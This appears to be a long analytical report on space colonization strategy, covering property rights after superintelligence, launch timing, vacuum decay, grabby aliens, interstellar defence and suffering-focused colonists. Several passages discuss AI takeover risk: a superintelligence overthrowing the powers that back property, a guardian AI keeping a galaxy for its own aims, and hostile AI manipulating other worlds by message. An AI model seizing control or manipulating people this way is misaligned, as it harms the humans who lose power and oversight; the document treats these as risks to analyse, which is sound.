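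Governments have begun to make claims in the solar system. Dinner (2026), in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*, reported that the US president had asserted America's right to develop and settle it under US law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate celestial bodies, and one government's proclamation binds the others only if they choose or are forced to accept it.

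In *On Owning Galaxies*, a January 2026 post, Simon Lermen ridicules the idea that shares in an AI company might one day be exchangeable for galaxies. Lermen thinks all property depends on force. A state or other power backs every property right, and a superintelligent AI would overthrow the powers that back ours, much as the Spanish used better weapons to take the Aztecs' gold. Even an AI that respected contracts could talk people into signing everything away, and a truly benevolent one would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. *Dos Capital* similarly points out that owners cannot count on lasting respect for their property even under normal conditions on Earth.

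The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Lermen that property might survive in one of several possible futures. If the AI is hostile, nobody gets anything. But if companies succeed in building systems that follow a published specification, obey the law and serve their users, which is roughly what they try to build now, government and business would carry on. Money could then keep its value, partly because nobody would have time to replace it. Lermen doubts that rules written for chatbots would still hold for something that could take over the world.

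Others think that even AI systems with their own aims would have a reason to leave human property alone. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes letting AI systems own property, so that they come to depend on the same institutions as everyone else. Seizing property would then be unattractive even when it is easy, because every owner would fear being next. Assadi argues on the podcast AXRP (*Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, 2026) that AI systems would therefore not rob or kill humans.

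A commenter on Lermen's post supported a similar view with a result from biology. John Maynard Smith studied contests in which animals either fight for a resource or give way. Animals that fight if they arrived first and retreat otherwise do better than those that always fight or always retreat. On this account, respect for the first arrival doesn't need a court to enforce it, and an AI that robbed humans might weaken a convention it relied on in dealing with other AIs.

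In the standard version of Maynard Smith's game, the convention is stable only if losing a fight costs more than the resource is worth. That could easily be true between two civilizations with well-defended galaxies, but it is much less likely between a superintelligence and people who cannot hurt it. Lermen had already considered a world with many AI systems, and expected them to respect one another's property but not humans' property. History gives this some support, since Spain took the Aztecs' gold without property rights collapsing in Spain. Assadi's argument works only if AI systems find it hard to separate humans' property from their own, which may be harder if humans and AI systems own companies together and owe each other money.

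A nightwatchman would be stronger than everyone else in its system, so it would not depend on anyone's fear of being next. That strength would also mean nobody there could stop it from keeping the galaxy if it turned out to have aims of its own.

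## When to launch and how much danger to accept

Forethought would hold back the first probes until people have agreed on rules for the colonies. A civilization that waits may lose territory to someone who leaves sooner, but hurrying could ruin that civilization or everybody. Wei Dai invented a small game in which the players' choice between these dangers depends on what they want.

### The button game

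Two players, A and B, play a game that at most one of them can win. A moves first and has three options. A can press a button, which gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise makes both players lose. A can surrender, in which case B wins. Or A can pass the button to B, who then has the same options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

Each player values its own win at 3 and a loss for both at 0. A also values a win by B at 2, but B places no value on a win by A.

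We can solve the game by starting from the end. If A passes, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B will press. A has to take this into account when choosing.

| A's move | What follows | Worth to A | Worth to A if it gave B's win no value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press | A wins (60%) or both lose (40%) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Pass | B presses | 1.2 | 0 |
| Surrender | B wins | 2 | 0 |

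A surrenders, but it would press the button if it placed no value on B winning. The position, odds and resources are the same in both cases, and only A's goal differs. A could copy B's strategy and use the button just as effectively, but doing so would endanger an outcome that A values.

In general, A surrenders if the value of B's win to A, divided by the value of A's own win, is greater than the chance that pressing succeeds. In Dai's game that ratio is two thirds and the chance is 60%, so A surrenders. If the button worked 90% of the time, A would press, as a selfish player would, so the two goals lead to different choices only when the danger is large.

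The outcome depends as much on B's goal as on A's. If B also valued A's win at 2, both would pass without risk, and each could expect 2.5. If neither cared about the other's win, A would press and there would be a 40% chance that nobody got anything, so B benefits from its indifference only because A does not share it.

The more colonists lose by waiting, the more tempting it is to launch before they have made the probes, or themselves, safe.

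### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how much a civilization that wants as many worthwhile lives as possible would lose by delaying colonization. The Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, the civilization would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If the stars instead powered computers running simulated people, it would lose about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

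Bostrom concludes that safety should come before speed, even though these numbers seem to favor hurrying. A delay loses only a small fraction of those lives, while a disaster that prevents colonization loses all of them. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he estimates that cutting the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's figures allow an even longer delay, since the reachable universe takes about 50 million years to shrink by 1%.

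Christiano has guessed that each year of delay reduces the future's value by about a billionth. That is five times the rate at which the reachable universe shrinks, which is one part in 5 billion per year, but it is still tiny. At Christiano's rate, a century of reflection makes up for the delay if it lowers the risk of disaster by one part in 10 million.

Stuart Armstrong, who calculated with Sandberg what it would take to reach every galaxy, gives similar advice in a blog post. He thinks colonists should take their time and do research, but go "very, very fast" when they leave. He would wait a million years for 0.1% more speed. By Ord's figures that is easily worth it, because the extra speed adds 0.3% to the volume within reach and the wait removes only 0.02%. Armstrong isn't troubled by the starlight wasted in the meantime, since nearly all of a star's energy is in its mass, and the Sun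 will radiate well under 1% of its mass in its whole life.

The advice to wait assumes a goal that counts a life equally whenever it is lived. Bostrom says that discounting the future a little would not change the conclusion, but he also considers people who care mainly about those already alive. They want today's people to live long enough to enjoy the colonies, so they have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that everyone dies of old age first. If 1% of today's people die each year, a year's delay loses 1% of the possible gain, and avoiding it justifies up to about one percentage point of extra risk. By Ord's figures, a civilization that counts total value should accept no more than one part in 5 billion for the same year, 50 million times less.

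A civilization that counts total value should still accept some large gambles. It should stake its home galaxy on an even chance of winning three more, because it would then have two galaxies on average. By the same reasoning, it should keep staking everything it has at the same odds. After ten such bets it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of owning about a million galaxies, and otherwise it would own nothing. A civilization that needs only one galaxy should refuse the first bet. Bostrom puts safety ahead of speed because delay loses so little value, and that is not a general reason to avoid gambles.

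### Why rivals change the sum

Christiano thinks the main reason to hurry at first is to claim nearby stars, if whoever arrives first gets them. Suppose one group launches immediately, and another thinks for 50 years before sending equally fast probes from the same star. Travel times to stars within 100 light-years might vary by a few years, so the second group loses practically all of those stars. The second group does much better at great distances, as another participant in the exchange with Christiano suggested. If random delays shift each probe's arrival by about a thousand years, the second group still arrives first about 49% of the time.

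The nearby stars are a tiny share of the total, but a group that holds them has an advantage in the race for the rest because it can pool their resources for faster launches. A reader of Armstrong's post added that such a group might also block a latecomer's probes or stop them from leaving. The same reader expected some people to go early for fear that a single power would soon be strong enough to forbid it.

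Even if we ignore the nearby stars, a rival can make a long pause a close call when it would otherwise be clearly worthwhile. Suppose a century of study would cut a civilization's risk of a fatal mistake from 10% to 5%, and that a mistake would ruin only whoever made it. With no rival, waiting makes the civilization five percentage points safer and loses it one part in 50 million of the galaxies. Now suppose a rival launches today. If the civilization also launches today, it can expect 90% of an even share, or 45% of the galaxies. If it waits, it comes first about 47% of the time and can expect 95% of that, which is slightly less than 45%. So it should launch now, unless it places some value on what the rival would do with the galaxies. If it valued the rival's galaxies two thirds as much as its own, as A does in Dai's game, it should wait.

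An agreement could restore the case for waiting. Christiano's best guess is that people will reach one quickly, before colonization starts, so that those who think slowly don't fall far behind. Many might then set out at different times over years or decades. He doesn't consider this particular outcome very likely, and he isn't sure that any general pause would last long enough for biological humans to reflect much.

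### Launching first and deciding later

A civilization that cannot reach an agreement could launch probes at once and decide their purpose later. Each probe would claim its target, build enough industry to defend it and wait for instructions from home. Shulman suggested something like this for colonists who have not yet worked out what a happy life is.

The plan works because light is faster than any probe. If the instructions leave 1,000 years after the probes, no probe waits at its target for more than 1,000 years, and distant ones wait less. If we ignore the expansion of space, a radio signal sent a billion light-years arrives about 10 million years before a probe that left at the same time at 0.99*c*. People at home could therefore think for 10 million years before sending instructions, and every probe going farther than a billion light-years would still receive them before it landed.

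The deadline for sending instructions that can still reach every probe depends on how fast the probes travel. A probe averaging 0.99*c* gets 99% as far as light can, and by Ord's figures the range of a new signal takes about 150 million years to shrink by 1%, so the deadline is about 150 million years away. If the probes average 0.8*c*, it is more than 3 billion years away.

The designers must still decide before launch how a probe treats anyone it meets, how hard it fights for its claim and whose orders it obeys. Whoever controls the transmitter that sends those orders would control the galaxies, so the race to launch could become a struggle for it.

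Civilizations also have to decide what a probe does if no orders ever come, and their choice would depend on their goals. One that wants as many happy lives as possible would include a rough plan for creating them, in case disaster struck at home. One that mainly fears doing harm would have its probes stay idle or shut down. The two fleets would look the same as long as the transmitter was working.

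### Dangers that spread with the colonists

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that settling many stars is dangerous in itself, not only when a civilization launches too early or too carelessly. Spreading out protects a civilization from disasters such as an asteroid impact or a nearby exploding star. But Stone lists others that could cross a whole galaxy, such as self-copying weapons, or strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert any ordinary matter it touched into more of itself. The most extreme example is vacuum decay.

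Light takes thousands of years to cross a galaxy, so the settlements in it would become independent, and a single one could destroy them all. Suppose there are 100 billion settled systems, and each has a one in a trillion chance per century of causing such a disaster. The chance that at least one does is about 10% in the first century and 63% within a thousand years. Stone thinks the most likely cause would be somebody trying to end suffering on an enormous scale, but the argument also applies to other motives and to accidents.

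Stone would ban interstellar travel until people know how to govern a galaxy. The government would have to travel with the colonists or ahead of them, recognize and watch for every route to disaster, and be impossible to overthrow. Stone admits that this nearly describes God. The nightwatchman, the AI guard that Forethought wants on every probe, would attempt the same thing with fewer powers. But a premature launch might not lead to disaster, because early ships would be slow and early settlers probably in no rush to move on, so a faster expedition could catch up and bring them under the rules.

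The calculation treats each system's risk as independent of the others. If every colony ran the same careful software, or if advanced civilizations tended to reach the same moral conclusions, a hundred billion colonies might be little more dangerous than one. But a fault in shared software could appear in every colony at once.

Repetition also can't make an impossible event happen. Stone has since estimated a 20% to 70% chance, "depending on the day", that any disasters of this kind are real and able to destroy a galactic civilization. The title's "probably" seems too strong when the estimate is below 50%.

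### Could anyone trigger vacuum decay?

Empty space may be metastable, meaning that its state is long-lived but does not have the lowest possible energy. *Destroying the universe* (2026), an essay on whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay, compares such a state to a fizzy drink. A tiny gas bubble in the drink shrinks away because enlarging its surface would take more energy than the added volume would release. Above a critical size, growth releases more energy than it takes, so the bubble expands. A large enough bubble of lower-energy vacuum would likewise grow, at almost the speed of light, and destroy everything it reached with practically no warning.

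Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 specialists about vacuum decay and received 20 replies. On average, respondents gave a 45.6% probability that our vacuum is metastable and, if it is, an 18.8% probability that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. Few answers to the second question were close to the average, since eleven respondents gave 0% and five gave 90% or more.

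Some who answered 0% argued that the hot early universe or some later natural event would already have triggered decay if anything could. Those at the other extreme thought a determined civilization could eventually do anything the laws of physics allow. Stone, who led the survey, found this persuasive and gave vacuum decay a 50% chance of being possible. A reader of Stone's post objected that the laws of physics allow a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter to build it from.

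With so few replies, the averages don't mean much. Stone and colleagues also suspect that some physicists gave low answers, probably without realizing it, because they remembered past scares about particle colliders.

*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that an advanced civilization could trigger decay at about 25%. Its answer to the argument from nature is that cosmic rays mostly test collisions between two particles. One possible trigger is a perfectly coordinated shell of a huge number of Higgs bosons, the particles associated with the field that gives other particles mass, all moving inward together. Nature would never produce that by accident. The energy required is less than a kilojoule, about enough to lift a 100-kilogram weight by a metre, but the essay finds no workable way to arrange the particles. Another possible trigger is a tiny black hole. Making one with existing accelerator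 methods would take a machine almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way. Physicists disagree about whether the black hole would then trigger decay, and the essay considers it unlikely.

If triggering decay takes the resources of a galaxy, the first colonies could not do it, and there is time to agree on rules after the first launches. The reachable universe would also contain at most 20 billion relevant independent actors, one per galaxy, rather than 10²², one per star. The essay still advises against letting everyone colonize as they please, because a single galaxy could be enough to trigger decay.

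### Outrunning a disaster

In a reply to Stone's post, one reader suggested that fast probes could keep part of a civilization safe from any disaster. If the probes fly apart at nearly the speed of light, nothing that starts behind them can catch them all. The expansion of space will eventually help too, because after 100 to 150 billion years disasters elsewhere will be unable to reach the Local Group. The reader accepted that a disaster could still destroy most of what the civilization had built.

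An appendix to *Destroying the universe* models colonists who spread at the speed of light and settle some galaxies that immediately trigger vacuum decay. The resulting bubbles of decay can never catch the frontier, and the expansion of space limits how far they spread. By the essay's formula, if 1,000 galaxies trigger decay, about 1% of all settled galaxies survive, nearly all of them near the outer edge.

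Slower colonists can also escape if it takes a long time to trigger decay after settling a galaxy, because each bubble then starts later and can reach less of the universe. If it took 100 million years, a frontier moving faster than about 99.4% of the speed of light would stay ahead. The bubbles could reach a slower frontier, and if there were many triggers, almost nothing would survive. So even a civilization that launches late out of caution has a reason to travel as fast as it can.

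Other disasters are easier to survive. Another reply to the post argued that most of the disasters on Stone's list either allow some defence, as self-copying weapons do, or depend on doubtful physics. *Space settlement and the time of perils* considers hostile superintelligent AI that tries to trick other planets by sending them messages. Some worlds would probably cut off communication, and others might give up modern technology. With enough settlements, the future would be large even if only a minority survived. This is a good reason to spread widely if the main danger is a message, but cutting off communication would not stop vacuum decay.

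### Four goals and one launch date

Suppose a civilization can launch now with a 10% risk of losing everything, or wait 10 million years and cut the risk to 1%. If it wants as much total value as possible and has no rivals, it should wait, because it gives up only 0.2% of the galaxies to lower the risk by nine percentage points. A rival about to launch could reverse that decision. A civilization satisfied by one galaxy should also wait, and can ignore a rival that threatens neither its home nor the stability of the vacuum. One that puts avoiding disaster first might never launch for its own benefit, but if others were about to leave, it might have to send probes ahead of them to stop them from causing a catastrophe. It could then launch on the same day as a civilization racing its rivals for galaxies. A civilization that discounts the future by 1% a year would wait less than ten years for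 the same reduction in risk, and might not bother with other galaxies at all because they take so long to reach.

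## Meeting alien life on the way

A civilization's probes may land where something already lives. It could be bacteria in an ocean, people with stone tools, or another civilization that has been expanding for a billion years. Only the expanding civilization can fight back, so the fate of the other two depends almost entirely on what the colonist wants.

### A planet with life but no technology

Suppose a probe finds a planet full of animals, none of which makes tools. Colonists who want to calculate pi would take the planet apart along with the rest of the system. Colonists who value wild nature would leave it alone and keep others away. Those who want to understand life would watch the animals and eventually would probably want to experiment on them. Those who want to relieve suffering might redesign the animals, or painlessly sterilize the planet if they thought the animals' lives were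 mostly bad.

These plans conflict. Protectors can't preserve a planet that someone else has dismantled, and they would have to treat even well-meaning reformers as invaders. Who agrees with whom also depends on the kind of life. Bacteria presumably don't suffer, but a reformer might still want them gone, as the pi-calculators do, to make sure that animals never evolve on their planet. Protectors also disagree among themselves. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* gives Earth about 1.1 billion years before it becomes uninhabitable for complex life. Protectors who want life to continue would shade such a planet as its star brightened, while those who want nature to take its course would let the life there die.

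All these colonists would probably start by sampling the life they find, because samples take almost no resources to collect and knowing how often life arises helps any colonist estimate how many rivals lie ahead. They would also all want to arrive early. Colonists who want to protect alien life would want this because a colonist whose goal is to calculate pi might otherwise get there first.

How much territory protectors give up depends on how common life is and how much they leave for it. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light. Colonists who live on starlight could leave a similar planet that share and take nearly all the rest, as long as they kept their waste heat away from it. Colonists who want the star's mass would have to spare the whole star or replace its light with an artificial source. More generous protectors might leave the whole galaxy, so that whatever evolves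 there can eventually expand. The table shows the share of the reachable universe that protectors give up under each rule, assuming 10²² stars spread evenly over Ord's 20 billion galaxies.

| Systems with life | Leave the planet its starlight | Leave the whole system | Leave the whole galaxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in ten | Less than a ten-billionth | 10% | Practically everything |
| One in a trillion | Practically nothing | A trillionth | 39% |
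| One in a quadrillion | Practically nothing | A quadrillionth | 0.05% |

If only one star system in a trillion has life, a civilization that avoids those systems gives up almost nothing, but one that avoids every galaxy containing life loses more than a third of what it could reach.

### When frontiers meet

Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, adapted a model of how bubbles form and spread during a phase transition. Expanding civilizations appear at random places, and each spreads outward in a sphere at a constant speed until it runs into others. Let *f*(*t*′) be the rate at which they appear per unit of volume at time *t*′, and let *V*(*t*′, *t*) be the volume that one born at *t*′ would fill by time *t* if nobody blocked it. The share of space still unsettled at time *t* is then

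*g*(*t*) = exp[−∫ *f*(*t*′) *V*(*t*′, *t*) d*t*′],

with the integral running from the beginning of the universe to *t*. The integral is the average number of spheres that would have covered a given point by then, and the exponential gives the chance that none has. When the average is one, 37% of space is still empty. When it is three, only 5% is.

Olson assumes that all expanding civilizations have reached the limits of technology, so nobody retakes settled territory. In his main example, frontiers move at half the speed of light, and colonists need 100 million years to put a region to use. One expanding civilization appears every billion years in each cube of space about 4.6 billion light-years on a side. Colonists would then already be using about 88% of the universe. A civilization that started today would get an average of about 300 times the volume of the Virgo Supercluster, but only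 about 1/65,000 of the volume that a flash of light sent today could reach. A very early civilization would get hundreds of times more than one starting today. Olson chose the example's inputs to give convenient timescales and does not call them the most probable.

Ignoring delays, the territory that each type of civilization takes depends on how often the type appears multiplied by the cube of its speed. Expanders at 0.5*c* can therefore compete with others that are 100,000 times as common but travel at 0.01*c*. The best strategy can also change with the date. Olson compares a type that travels at 0.52*c* and needs 100 million years to use a region with a type that travels at 0.5*c* and needs only 10 million. The faster type gets more territory if both start early, while space is still empty, but the type with the shorter delay gets more in a crowded universe. Neither result depends on what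 the territory is for, and Olson warns that "success" here means average territory, not utility.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) simplifies the model to separate galaxies and a single speed. The simpler model is easier to work with, but it can no longer be used to compare strategies.

In the 2021 paper on loud aliens, Hanson and his co-authors use a similar model to explain why humans appeared so early. Evolution may have needed several very unlikely steps to produce us. With *n* such steps, the chance that a place has completed them all by time *t* grows as *t*ⁿ, which strongly favours late arrivals. If planets around small, long-lived stars can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, over 99% of advanced life should appear after us. The paper's explanation is that "grabby" civilizations, which expand fast and visibly change the space they hold, will soon fill the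 universe, leaving no empty space for later civilizations to appear in.

The model has three parameters: how often grabby civilizations appear, how fast they expand, and the power *n*. We don't see large alien territories in the sky, which suggests that the speed is high. Slow expanders would be visible long before they arrived, whereas fast ones arrive soon after their light does. By the model's estimates, grabby civilizations already hold 40–50% of the universe, each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

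Neighbours like these give a civilization slightly more reason to hurry than Ord's solitary one has. If both frontiers move at nearly the speed of light, launching a year late moves the border back by half a light-year. A territory of 30 million galaxies, about 1.5 billion light-years in radius at the paper's density of galaxies, would shrink by one part in a billion, and a territory of 100,000 galaxies by one part in 150 million. Travelling 1% faster than the neighbours adds about 1.5% to the territory, enough to make up for a delay of between 2 and 15 million years. Distant aliens therefore weaken the case for careful preparation only slightly, unlike rivals from the same star.

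These estimates may be wrong. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that machines might expand without any large visible signature, in which case an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. The estimates also depend on how one reasons from the fact that we exist, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* considers several theories of how to do so.

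Sandberg asks where a civilization should send its probes if it expects alien rivals. Nearby sites are probably still free, but there are few of them, and very distant ones will probably be taken by the time a probe arrives. Most of the available territory lies in between, at a distance that scales as λ^(−1/3), where λ is the rate at which civilizations appear per unit of spacetime. By this formula, if they appear a thousand times less often, the best distance is ten times as great. However, a cube root fits a number of civilizations per volume of space. For a steady rate per volume per year, I get a fourth root, so the distance grows only 5.6 times. If a civilization doesn't know even the order of magnitude of λ, Sandberg's rule gives equal priority to each doubling of distance, out to the edge of the reachable universe.

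### What the aliens would do with it

Sandberg's rule suits colonists who want only as much territory as possible. For anyone else, the value of getting somewhere first depends on what would have happened there otherwise. Suppose a system is worth 1 if we use it, and we can reach it before the aliens only by burning 0.2 of it. Getting there first is then better only if the aliens' use of the system would be worth less than 0.8 to us.

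| Worth to us of the aliens' use | If we race | If we let them have it | Gain from racing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.8 | −1 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Racing is better whenever the aliens' use of space is worth less than 0.8 to us. A paperclip maximizer would nearly always race, since hardly any aliens will make paperclips. The Eudaimonians, who want happy lives, should hold back if the aliens want much the same thing, but they would have to be confident of that. If the aliens' use is worth either 0.9 or −1, racing is better unless the chance that it is worth 0.9 is at least 95%. Colonists may well have to decide before they know anything about the aliens.

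Colonizers don't know which systems aliens would take. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) uses a simulation to estimate how common expanding civilizations are. It relies on the self-indication assumption, which treats our existence as evidence that civilizations like ours are common, though some decision theories lead to the same choices without it. Expanding civilizations can't be too common, however, since none seems to have reached our galaxy. The paper's median estimate is that one Earth-like planet in about 26 quadrillion produces a civilization that spreads between galaxies.

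Aliens would still be common enough to leave us with little. On average, our probes would find 95% of the reachable universe already settled and would reach the other 5% first. If we stayed home, aliens would eventually settle 64% of that 5%, and the rest would stay empty. Under other assumptions about planets and travel, the 64% ranges from 49% to 81%. In a comment, Finnveden expressed more confidence in a range of 30% to 95% than in the details behind it.

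Finnveden writes the value of our expansion as

*sp*(*v* − *qa*),

where *s* is the amount of space we would get and *p* is the chance that we survive to get it. Each unit of space is worth *v* in our use and *a* in the aliens' use, and *q* is the share they would otherwise take. With *q* at 0.64, preventing human extinction is only 36% as valuable to someone who likes alien civilizations as much as ours as it is to someone who gives them no value. To someone who expects them to do as much harm as we would do good, it is 1.64 times as valuable. If life is so rare that *q* is close to zero, then *a* drops out, and all these people have the same reason to expand.

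The same figure affects when racing is worthwhile. Suppose a civilization that refuses to race still gets the 36% of systems that nobody else would take, and loses the rest to aliens. It averages 0.36 + 0.64*a* per system, compared with 0.8 if it races everywhere. Racing is now better only if *a* is below about 0.69, because some of what the civilization burns by racing would go toward systems it would have gotten anyway.

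Hanson argues more broadly in *What Is At Stake?* that if aliens will control the whole universe within a billion years, its future does not depend on us alone. This is reassuring if you expect to value what they build, but not if your only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips.

### Whether galaxies can be conquered

This report has so far assumed that whoever arrives first keeps the territory. In November 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that this is roughly what would happen, because war between galaxies strongly favours the defender. Rob Wiblin presented the argument in 2026 for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. The argument uses a scenario in which two civilizations have equal resources and the best possible technology, one in the Milky Way and the other in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away.

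The attacker has three kinds of weapon. The first is a laser powered by a galaxy's stars, which could deliver 10³⁵ watts to a planet, enough to blow Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, but this doesn't match the energies given.) The beam arrives without warning, but the attacker has to aim it using information that is 5 million years old by the time it hits. It can hit stars and planets, because their orbits are predictable, but a habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second could be 1,000 times the Earth-Sun distance from where the attacker expected it.

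The second weapon is a projectile that travels at close to the speed of light and steers toward its target. If the projectile travels at 0.9*c* and the defender sees the launch, the defender has more than a quarter of a million years' warning. The defender only needs to blind the projectile and push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it did. The third option is invasion ships, which have to brake on arrival. For thousands of years, their exhaust would show the defender where they were, and any reinforcements would be millions of years away.

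A careful defender would take its stars apart and spread the hydrogen among billions of moving habitats. Wiblin quotes Millidge as saying that attacking it would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". Wiblin concludes that most galaxies will stay with whoever settles them first, and that even a paperclip maximizer would make more paperclips by staying home than by invading its neighbours.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, a physics review of Millidge's essay, raises nine objections, three of them major. The largest is an error of ten orders of magnitude in diffraction, the spreading of light as it travels. Millidge supposed that mirrors thousands of kilometres across would be enough. For infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre, I estimate that hitting a spot a few hundred kilometres in radius in Andromeda would take an array about 100 million kilometres across. The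 review also rejects sheltering habitats behind a black hole, because the black hole's gravity would focus the beam. According to the review, Millidge's main conclusion may still hold. Correcting the diffraction error supports that conclusion, because it makes attacking harder.

The defender's advantage is probably smaller between neighbouring stars, where the attacker's information is only years old. Groups that share a galaxy therefore have more to fear from each other than from groups in other galaxies. A young civilization is also easy to destroy while everything it has orbits one star, so spreading to other stars early serves any goal that requires its holder to survive, at least as a backup.

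But scattering is harder for some goals than for others. Colonists who want to calculate pi can put their computers on wandering orbits, although a computer spread over light-years passes messages slowly between its parts. Colonists who want to protect a living planet cannot hide it without moving it, and a laser can hit a planet that stays in its orbit. Those who value natural stars have the same problem. Even if defence is easy in general, these colonists may have to protect the few things that are hard to defend.

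Conquest is also still possible under defence dominance. If attacking takes ten times the resources of defending, a civilization with a hundred galaxies could overwhelm a neighbour that had one and used all of it to resist. The attacker would use up ten galaxies to gain at most one, so a paperclip maximizer wouldn't bother, but locusts, the colonists who want only to spread, might. A civilization that abhors what its neighbour is doing has more to gain. If it values a galaxy at 1 in its own use and −1 in the neighbour's, taking the galaxy is worth 2, so it should be willing to devote up to twice as many resources to the war as a paperclip maximizer would.

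### Threatening to burn what you own

Sandberg treats settled territory as safe because an owner about to lose it could destroy its resources first. This threat works only if the invader believes it. A destroyed galaxy is worth nothing to anyone, so a defender that has lost the war will prefer destroying its galaxy to surrendering it only if it considers the invader's use of it worse than nothing.

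If the Eudaimonians are losing a galaxy to colonists who would fill it with misery, their threat to burn it is credible, because an empty galaxy is better by their own standards. If the invaders would also create happy lives, almost as well as the Eudaimonians, the threat is a bluff. A paperclip maximizer that is losing to pi-calculators has no preference between burning the galaxy and losing it, so a small reason, such as maintaining its reputation among other neighbours, would be enough to make it burn the galaxy. Locusts who enjoy consumption for its own sake would hardly need a reason. Protectors of living planets are in the weakest position, since carrying out the threat could kill what they wanted to save. If an invader offers to spare those planets, the protectors should probably accept.

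A defender could get around this by building machines that burn the galaxy automatically if anyone invades. Its goals would then no longer affect whether it carried out its threat, though it would still have to convince invaders that the machines existed. The machines might also go off by mistake. If the chance of that were one in a million per year, it would probably happen within a million years, before an invader from Andromeda could arrive. Paperclip maximizers and Eudaimonians would hate to lose a galaxy that way, while Locusts might not mind.

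Even a credible threat to burn the galaxy fails to deter some invaders. Sandberg makes an exception for those with goals other than resources, and the clearest case is an invader that objects to what the defender does with its galaxy. If the invader values that use at −1, it would prefer the galaxy burned, so carrying out the threat would give it part of what it wants.

Such an invader may be able to get what it wants without a war. Finnveden imagines a neighbour that experiments on minds with no regard for their suffering, and a civilization that pays it to use something like an anaesthetic. If the neighbour cares only about its results, it might accept a small payment. But it would then know that someone will pay to prevent suffering, which could give it a reason to threaten to cause more.

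## Colonists who want to prevent suffering

Colonists who want to prevent suffering also have to consider the suffering their own expansion could cause. Colonizing at full speed might require machines that can suffer, or wars with whoever is in the way. *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* (Buhler, 2023) argues that colonists who care about this will be more cautious, and will therefore lose territory to colonists who don't.

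Buhler compares two groups that both value pleasure. One also objects to suffering, while the other objects to nothing. If the first group expanded at full speed, it would cause some suffering as well as create value. Buhler calls the ratio of suffering to value the group's "disvalue penalty". Suppose the ratio is two to ten and the group thinks one unit of suffering cancels one unit of value. It would then give up as much as a fifth of its territory to avoid all the suffering. If the suffering outweighed the value, it would rather stay at home than expand at full speed. The second group's penalty is zero however much suffering it causes, so it never has this reason to slow down.

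The Eudaimonians, who want happy lives, can race first and create those lives later. Buhler accepts that colonists can postpone working out how to create happy minds. But colonists can't wait until after the race to prevent suffering that happens during it.

### What colonists cannot put off

The software that runs probes and factories might learn from something like pain, since negative reinforcement may help with many tasks. Colonists also need to plan how to avoid wars before they meet any potential opponents, and to protect their instructions from errors and hackers. Buhler imagines someone called Bob who values buildings and dislikes trees. A mistake in instructions for creating happy minds is more likely to produce miserable ones than a mistake in Bob's instructions is to produce a forest, because happy and miserable minds are so similar.

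Shulman answered the worry about probes by saying that they do little computation in flight. For a rough sense of scale, Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter plan sends about 165 billion probes, not counting those that later spread to each galaxy's stars. If each probe's control system spent a year in pain, the total would be 165 billion years of suffering, equal to 20 years of constant pain for everyone alive today. But the 10 billion inhabitants Bostrom imagined for a single star system would together live that many years in less than 17 years.

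Shulman seems right that suffering in flight would be tiny compared with what happens after the race, but it could still be enormous by any ordinary standard. In *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding asks whether any amount of good could outweigh the extreme and incessant suffering of trillions of beings. Colonists who believe that no amount could would not be reassured by Shulman's comparison.

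This affects the race only if machines that suffer work better than machines that don't. A reader of an earlier essay by Buhler compared fully mature technology to the summit of a mountain. Nobody knows whether the summit has one path or many. If there are many, colonists who refuse to create minds that suffer can take another path. If the only path requires such minds, colonists who take it will reach the summit and dominate those who refuse.

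Even if a painless path exists, it matters whether caution takes extra time once or at every stop. Suppose a century of research at home produces a painless control system as good as any other, and random delays shift arrival dates by about a thousand years. The careful group then still arrives first about 47% of the time. If the painless system instead needs ten extra years at each stop, it adds 30 years over three stops, which hardly matters. Over the 500 stops of a frontier like Hanson's, it adds 5,000 years, and the careful group almost never arrives first.

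Research of this kind could also reduce the suffering that rivals cause. Buhler suggests developing effective safeguards in advance, so that colonists who care little about suffering could prevent it without giving up much.

### Selection within and between civilizations

Buhler's argument is one case of the wider thesis that values favouring expansion will be over-represented among those who end up with the most space. Buhler considers this thesis almost trivially true but is very unsure how strong the effect is.

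Part of the selection happens within a single civilization. In *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference*, Buhler imagines that Denmark wants to create as much good and as little bad as possible, while France just wants to occupy space. The Danes have to divide their efforts between expanding and making sure they do so safely, whereas the French can put everything into expanding. Cautious people could join the reckless project and argue for restraint from inside, but Buhler expects the project to push out anyone who slows it down, leaving only those who don't argue very hard.

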